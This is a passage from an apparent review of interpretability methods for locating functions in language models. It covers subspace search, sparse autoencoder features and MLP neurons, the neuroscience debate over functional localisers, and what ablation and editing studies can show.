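The training objective can inflate an effect too. Distributed alignment search, the method behind Boguraev and colleagues' results on filler-gap sentences, often learns a direction whose effect exceeds that of patching the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this happens when the rest of the state has the opposite effect on the output. If the whole state moves the logit difference by 1 and the learned direction moves it by 3, the remaining directions must contribute about −2. Cross-entropy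 training favours such directions because the loss keeps falling as the effect grows. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. Most of the excess vanished when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole state's effect. An effect larger than the whole state's is therefore not evidence of a cleaner localisation.

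Saha and colleagues tested their method with several controls. For ten of the motion and colour networks, they compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in different directions. The learned maps had a mean index of 0.261 and the random ones 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled targets reached 0.010. In the networks trained on 11 tasks, pairs of tasks that share most of their computation never scored above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. These controls make it unlikely that the linear map created the separation in the recurrent networks. They also reduce a concern about the researchers' decision to save the version of each map that did best on a rough measure of dissociation.

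None of these controls covers the language models. The separation disappeared when the researchers repeated the shuffled-label test on a vision model, but they did not run that test on syntax and semantics. This control matters more for nearest-neighbour tests than for ablation, because nearest-neighbour tests depend on distances. A map can stretch a faint signal so much that it determines which sentences are neighbours. Some of the vision maps had condition numbers around 10,000.

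### Sparse autoencoder features

Saha and colleagues start from two named functions. A sparse autoencoder looks for useful directions without being told what to separate. It is a separate network that rewrites a state as

$$\mathbf x = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf v_i + \mathbf b + \boldsymbol\epsilon(\mathbf x).$$

Each $\mathbf v_i$ is a learned direction, or feature, and $f_i$ is its activation. The vector $\mathbf b$ is constant, and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is the error, the part of the state that the features do not reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the total activation, so only a few features are active at once. There can be many more features than dimensions, so each of the pentagon's five directions could have its own feature.

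*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) treated these features as the parts of Pythia-70M. It used integrated gradients to score each feature and each error term, kept those above a threshold, and scored the connections between them in the same way. On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favours features somewhat, because one error term is a vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Leaving out the error terms of the residual stream severely reduced performance.

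The features let researchers read the steps of a circuit. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues examined a circuit of 86 nodes. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the phrase that follows the subject and help carry the subject's number to the end of that phrase. The circuit overlapped substantially with the one for agreement across a prepositional phrase, and less with the one for simple sentences. The LSTM studied by Lakretz and colleagues also had a separate mechanism for long-distance agreement. But the 86 nodes recover only 21% of the model's performance, so much of the mechanism lies outside them.

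Features also separated two functions better than neurons did in a test with biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. Marks and colleagues ablated 55 features that a person had judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, near chance. Ablating 55 neurons raised accuracy only to 75.5% and lowered agreement with gender only to 73.2%, even though the researchers had used the balanced labels to choose those neurons.

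### The case for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such comparisons used the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream and of an MLP block's output, where no activation function favours one axis over another. On the same four agreement tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits made from activations inside the MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than those made from the blocks' outputs. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

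Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found groups of neurons for Texas, for capitals and for saying "Austin". For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

Features have other faults besides their reconstruction error and the compute needed to train them. One concept can split into several features, and a general feature may fail to activate in cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

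The result for agreement removes much of the evidence that neurons are too numerous to form useful circuits. It provides less evidence about modularity. The circuits compared contain only MLP neurons, so the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb work normally throughout. The 200 neurons may also serve other functions, so the circuit may be small without being specialised. Switching to features may not help, since Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that feature circuits, like neuron circuits, are not both specific to a task and consistent across its examples.

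The apparent conflict with Saha and colleagues comes mostly from the choice of coordinates. Their permutation test on language models used a layer's output, which consists of residual-stream units, so its failure isn't evidence against the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues and Han and colleagues searched.

### Choosing between them

MLP neurons are a sensible place to start because searching them takes little compute. If ablating two sets of neurons produces a double dissociation, the researcher doesn't need a learned map. If the sets overlap or each ablation damages both functions, the researcher has shown only that the functions can't be separated neuron by neuron.

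A subspace search suits researchers who can already name the two functions and write a contrast for each. They should try a rotation before a general linear map, because a rotation has less freedom to produce a separation that isn't in the model. With either method, they should compare the result with those from shuffled labels and matched random maps, and run an ablation that measures behaviour on new sentence templates. If they patch a learned direction, they should also report the effect of patching the whole state.

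Features are more useful when the intermediate steps are unknown, as in subject-verb agreement across a clause, and when the model already has a good autoencoder. A study that uses features should report how much of the effect passes through the error terms. If most of it does, the named features do not yet explain the behavior, and a circuit of MLP neurons is a better basis for comparing functions.

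## What a located set can show about representation

Suppose a researcher has located the units that respond more to "The keys on the cabinet" than to "The key on the cabinet". These units might represent the number of the subject, or they might respond to words that end in "s". To find out, the researcher can record the same units' activations on new sentences. "The children near the toy" has a plural subject without a final "s", and "The boss near the toy" has a singular subject with one. If the units respond to "children" as they do to "keys", and to "boss" as they do to "key", they respond to grammatical number rather than to the final "s".

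Fixing the list first keeps the researcher from picking whichever units fit the hypothesis. Llama-3.2-3B has 86,016 units, so about 86 of them would pass a test at p < 0.001 even if none responded to number. Researchers can also compare located sets across models and use them to investigate whether a linguist's category is also a category in the model. On this view, localisation is a starting point for studying representation. In 2006, neuroscientists argued over how good a starting point it is.

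### The dispute over localisers in neuroscience

In *Divide and conquer*, Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) compare a brain region to the Gulf Stream. The place where the current leaves the coast can shift by as much as a hundred kilometres, so oceanographers find the current by water temperature or satellite photograph before they measure anything in it. A localiser similarly finds a brain region whose position varies from person to person. Saxe and colleagues add that testing a hypothesis in a few regions chosen beforehand gives more statistical power than testing it in tens of thousands of voxels.

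One of their examples is a region that responds more strongly to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. The region could be responding to the layout of a room or to the many objects in it. In a second experiment, Epstein and Kanwisher showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms without furniture, and the furniture alone in random arrangements. The region responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, so layout seemed enough to explain its response.

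Saxe and colleagues don't assume that every located region is a real component of the mind. Researchers who had located some frontal and parietal regions argued against treating them as units, because the regions responded in so many kinds of task.

In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) had argued that a localiser is often an incomplete factorial design, meaning one that doesn't test every combination of its factors. In *Commentary on*, a reply to the defence, Friston and Henson (2006) give the example of a localiser that contrasts faces with objects during a memory task, followed by a main experiment with a different task. If the response to faces depends on the task, the researcher can't separate the two effects. They propose running all the combinations in one experiment, using one factor to find the voxels and testing the other factors there.

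Selecting by one factor need not bias the test of another. Let $a$ be a unit's response to an agreement violation in short sentences, and $b$ its response in long ones. If the measurement errors in $a$ and $b$ are independent, then for those errors

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a+b,\ a-b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) - \mathrm{Var}(b),$$

which is zero when the two are equally noisy. Choosing units with a high $a+b$ therefore doesn't use noise that would inflate $a-b$, the effect of sentence length. It does inflate $a+b$ itself, which is why Saxe and colleagues want separate data for estimating the size of the original effect.

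Much of this dispute is easy to resolve for language models, because running thousands more sentences through a model takes little effort, whereas scanner time is scarce. Researchers can locate units on one set of sentences, run a full factorial design on another, and record every unit in the model, not just the located ones.

Friston and Henson's other objections still apply. One is that an average over a region can mislead if its parts respond differently from one another. Another is that two people may use different regions for the same function, and a localiser treats those regions as equivalent. For models, this is a reason to report where the located units are. AlKhamissi and colleagues reported this for 18 models and found that language units were distributed similarly over the layers before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

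Friston and Henson wrongly expected functionally defined regions to disappear from neuroscience. Almost twenty years later, AlKhamissi and colleagues described localisation as standard practice there. However, the method's continued popularity doesn't show that the objections to it have been answered.

### Sentences, word lists and Jabberwocky

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the located language units much as Epstein and Kanwisher used their scene region. They took four kinds of text from brain research, which together form a factorial design.

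| Text | Real content words | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Yes | Yes |
| Scrambled sentences | Yes | No |
| Jabberwocky sentences, with content words replaced by non-words such as "blay" | No | Yes |
| Scrambled Jabberwocky sentences | No | No |

The brain's language areas respond most to sentences, less to the two middle conditions and least to scrambled Jabberwocky. AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged responses over ten models and found a similar pattern in the language units but not in randomly chosen units.

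The difference between the first and last conditions shows only that the selection generalises to new items, because the localiser had selected units for almost exactly that contrast. The middle conditions are more informative. A unit that merely responded to familiar words should respond about equally to a sentence and to the same words in scrambled order, so the weaker response to scrambled sentences suggests that word order affects the units' responses.

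Predictability is harder to rule out. Ordinary sentences are the easiest of the four kinds of text to predict and scrambled Jabberwocky is probably the hardest, so units that track how well the model can predict its input could show the same pattern. Testing grammatical sentences with very surprising words would help separate the effect of predictability from that of structure.

The objection about averages applies here too. Suppose that half of the located units respond only to real words and the other half only to structure:

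| Units | Sentences | Scrambled sentences | Jabberwocky | Scrambled Jabberwocky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A set with separate units for words and structure can have the same average responses (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0) as a set in which every unit responds at those levels. The average therefore can't show whether a model processes words and structure in the same units, but the responses of individual units could.

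### Predicting brain activity

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether the language units predict activity in the human language network better than random units do. They fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, from the units' activations to recorded brain responses. They correlated its predictions with responses to sentences not used to fit it. They used two data sets, one from 15 people reading short passages and one from 5 people reading 1,000 separate sentences. The table gives the p-values for the difference between language units and random units.

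| Share of the model's units | Units in Llama-3-8B | Passages | Separate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125% | 40 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.0625% | 81 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| 0.125% | 163 | 0.138 | below 0.001 |
| 0.25% | 327 | 0.548 | 0.013 |
| 0.5% | 655 | 0.195 | 0.169 |
| 1% | 1,310 | 0.084 | 0.458 |

The language units had a clear advantage only in small sets. A thousand random units probably contain most of the information the regression needs, so the choice of units stops mattering. With only ten models, a small advantage could also go undetected.

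Set size had the opposite effect in the ablation results, where removing the top 1% did the most damage. The two findings are compatible because a regression can use information in the activations that the model itself doesn't use. But this evidence doesn't show that the top 1% of units are especially brain-like, even though removing them disables the model.

### The influence of a first language

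*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) makes more ambitious use of located units. The researchers trained small 12-layer models on English as a second language, after or alongside one of 15 first languages. They introduced English at the start, or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 training steps. They then ran the t-test localiser on BLiMP and kept the top 5% of units in the attention and MLP modules, about 3,200 in each model.

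The study compared the English grammar units of all 105 pairs of models. When English was present from the start, the number of shared units did not correlate significantly with the syntactic distance between the first languages (partial correlation 0.12, p = 0.225). When English was added after 16,000 steps, models with more similar first languages shared more units (partial correlation −0.23, p = 0.021). English-only models with the same tokenisers showed no such relation, so differences in tokenisation are unlikely to explain it.

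Issam and colleagues conclude that the first language "physically dictates" which units the second language shares, but correlations of this size don't support so strong a claim. The p-values are also probably too small, because each language appears in 14 of the 105 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

A more basic difficulty is that separately trained models have no common layout. If two models start from different random weights, their overlap should be near chance whatever languages they learned. Some correspondence between positions may remain when models start from the same weights. The paper describes its models as independently initialised but also mentions control models with identical random seeds, so it isn't clear how far positions can be compared. Comparing how units respond to the same sentences would avoid this problem. It would also fit the Gulf Stream analogy, in which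 a region is identified by its function when its position is unreliable.

The study also shows that context can change a located set. Issam and colleagues repeated the search with a first-language translation of the grammatical sentence placed before each English sentence. The grammar units had been most common in layers 5 to 7 but were now most common in layers 10 and 11. The researchers call this migration, meaning that different units pass the test in the new context, not that any neuron moves. Friston and Henson had warned that this might happen.

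The new units may not be grammar units either. The translation matches the grammatical English sentence better than the ungrammatical one, so a unit could separate the two by comparing each with the translation. In another experiment, the translation helped the models more than a first-language sentence with the same kind of structure but different words, so the translation's content matters.

The best evidence in the study comes from ablations within each model, which don't require matching neurons between models. Issam and colleagues measured how much more damage an ablation did when a translation came before the English sentence. For attention units, this extra damage was greater when the first language was syntactically closer to English, with a correlation of −0.73 between extra damage and syntactic distance in the models trained on English last. MLP units showed no such relation at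 any stage. This supports the claim that attention carries the influence of the first language into the English sentence, at least in models of this size.

The ablations are also a reason to be cautious about residual-stream units, which AlKhamissi and colleagues and Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched. Without a translation, ablating the selected residual-stream units lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random ones. Ablating selected attention and MLP units lowered it by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random ones.

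### Testing a linguist's category

BLiMP's categories come from linguistic theory, and a model trained to predict text might not divide grammar the same way. If the model does represent one of these categories, the units located for tests in that category should overlap more with one another than with the units located for tests in other categories.

In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study, agreement passed this test, but quantifiers and irregular forms did not. The units for each phenomenon in those two categories were stable across sentences, so the low overlap between phenomena isn't just noise. Some units were also shared across most of the theoretical categories, including one in the Gemma model that appeared in the sets for 52 of the 67 phenomena.

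A negative result applies only to the contrast the researchers used, and the filler-gap studies suggest that rules can share a mechanism that BLiMP's contrasts miss. A category that fails the overlap test is therefore worth testing again with a different contrast before anyone concludes that the model lacks it.

### Location and computation

Some psychologists object that we learn little about how a process works by knowing where it happens. A list of 860 units for agreement doesn't explain how the model finds the subject or ignores "cabinet". Two models could have agreement units in the same layers but use different rules, one finding the grammatical subject and the other using the first noun.

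Saxe and colleagues reply that the division of labour between regions can help decide between theories of the mind. If one theory treats two abilities as a single process and another treats them as separate, finding that they depend on separate regions favours the second. This argument holds only where the theories predict different things about the parts.

In a neural network, researchers can go further than localisation because they can read the weights and change the activations. Lakretz and colleagues used localisation to find the two number units in an LSTM, then examined the connections that control the units' gates to explain how the units keep the subject's number.

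### Selecting and testing on the same data

Saxe and colleagues use "voxel-sniffing" to describe the common mistake of searching for the voxel that best shows a predicted effect and then presenting its response as evidence for the effect. Noise partly affects which voxel is chosen, and the same noise then exaggerates the result. A top-1% set chosen from pure noise would look selective on the data used to select it, but its average $t$ on new data would be close to zero.

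Using separate data to locate and test units solves this problem. Kryvosheieva and colleagues located units using 500 sentence pairs for each phenomenon, then ablated those units and measured the effect on the other 500. They also found significant overlap between the units located on BLiMP and those located on other collections of sentences, which would not happen if the search had only selected units specific to BLiMP's templates.

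Issam and colleagues describe no such split for their ablations. The problem is milder there than in voxel-sniffing, because they selected units by activation and tested them by the model's accuracy, but the search may still have favoured units that matter for those particular sentences. Comparing the selected units with random ones doesn't remove this advantage, because the random units weren't chosen using those sentences.

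### Shared parts and shared algorithms

Earlier studies of circuit reuse often took shared parts as a sign that two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani object that some parts may be necessary for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, they found 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks.

One of those heads, of a kind researchers call an attention sink, sent 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the body of the prompt. The other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. Addition and science questions could both need these heads without sharing any step of reasoning. Li and Subramani also suggest that reusing general operations could help a model handle new tasks, so shared parts are worth studying even when they don't reveal a shared algorithm.

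Separate parts don't imply separate algorithms either. In the LSTM, the unit for plural subjects and the unit for singular ones store grammatical number in the same way, yet the lists of units located for each would not overlap.

To support a claim about algorithms, a researcher has to compare intermediate steps. For example, if two tasks compute the subject's number in the same form, replacing that value in one task with the value from the other should change the verb as predicted. A successful swap is much better evidence than a high Jaccard index, but only about the step the researcher swapped.

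### Double dissociation without modules

A double dissociation rules out the simplest account without modules, in which two functions draw on one common pool, but it doesn't rule out every such account. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a neural network that turned written words into meanings. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired the network's reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to a set of "clean-up" connections, which turn a rough meaning into an exact one, impaired its reading of concrete words more. The network had no module for either kind of word, and both kinds used both sets of connections.

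Simple numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that functions X and Y both need parts A and B, but in different amounts.

| Function | Needs from part A | Needs from part B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 30% |
| Y | 30% | 80% |

Two functions, X and Y, can show a perfect double dissociation even though each depends on both parts, A and B. This happens if damage that leaves half of A intact disrupts only X, and damage that leaves half of B intact disrupts only Y. Removing A completely would disrupt both functions and reveal that both depend on it.

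The parts differ in what they contribute, so the dissociation is evidence of specialisation, but that specialisation may not follow the researcher's labels. In Plaut's network, the parts specialised in different stages of processing, and the two kinds of word happened to depend on those stages to different degrees.

Studies of language models risk the same mistake because they often remove only a very small share of the model. When Han and colleagues ablated larger sets, the damage became less selective. The larger sets may include neurons that are less relevant, or parts that both domains need, as in the table above. Ablating the sets in stages and testing tasks that span the two domains would help distinguish these explanations.

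### Whether localisation helps with editing

If a model stores a fact in a known place, changing the weights there should be a good way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They located facts by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores the original activations at one layer and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. The layers with the largest effects were not reliably the best layers to edit. The choice of layer to edit predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

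The structure of a transformer suggests one reason. Suppose that an early MLP block adds 3.0 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and a later block adds 0.5. Tracing would point to the early block. But someone could edit the later block to add −4.0 instead, which would bring the total to −1.0 and make the model answer "Rome". Tracing measures where the current answer comes from, but an edit elsewhere can change that answer if its effect is large enough.

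The finding undermines the argument that researchers should edit a layer because they located the fact there. It also undermines the reverse argument, that a successful edit shows where the model stored the fact. The localisation could still be correct.

Editing a model can also have side effects. Li and Subramani point out that changing a weight matrix used by many tasks may affect all of them, and they cite evidence that editing methods can have low specificity. They expect their findings to matter less for methods that change directions in activation space, since these don't alter a whole component.

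Other results suggest that localisation can help when the located parts are specific enough. For example, Marks and colleagues made a classifier rely less on gender by ablating features. The benefit can also extend beyond the intended function, as it did when Kumon and Yanaka amplified the filler-gap heads.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge or an ability from a trained model. The ablations by Armstrong and colleagues suggest that its success will depend on the target. Deleting neurons would be a poor way to remove a model's knowledge of biomedicine, but it looks much more promising for a single language or for computer code. Silencing neurons temporarily is not the same as unlearning, however, because further training might restore what the model lost.

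A fair test of whether localisation helps unlearning or fine-tuning would apply the same procedure to the located parts, to random parts of the same size and type, and to the whole model. It would then compare the intended change, the side effects and how well the change lasts through further training. An accurate localisation can still give no advantage.

### Claims and the evidence they require

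| Claim | Evidence that falls short | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| These parts respond to the function | A high score on the data used to select them | The same response on new items and new templates |
| The model uses these parts | A classifier can read the function from them | Ablation on new sentences does more harm than ablating matched parts |
| The parts represent a particular property | The localiser contrast alone | Responses to new stimuli that separate the property from its rivals |
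| Two models have corresponding parts | Matching positions in separately initialised models | Similar responses to the same stimuli, and similar effects of ablation |
| A linguist's category is a category for the model | Overlap between two of its members | More overlap within the category than outside it, under more than one contrast, with matching effects of ablation |
| Two functions share an algorithm | Shared components | Matching intermediate steps that a researcher can swap between the tasks |
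| Two functions have separate modules | A double dissociation from one size of lesion | A double dissociation that persists as the lesions grow, on varied tasks |
| A set resembles the brain's language areas | Better prediction than random units at one set size | An advantage across set sizes, and similar responses from individual units as well as on average |
| The located parts are the best place to edit | A large effect in causal tracing | Better edits there than elsewhere, with no greater side effects |
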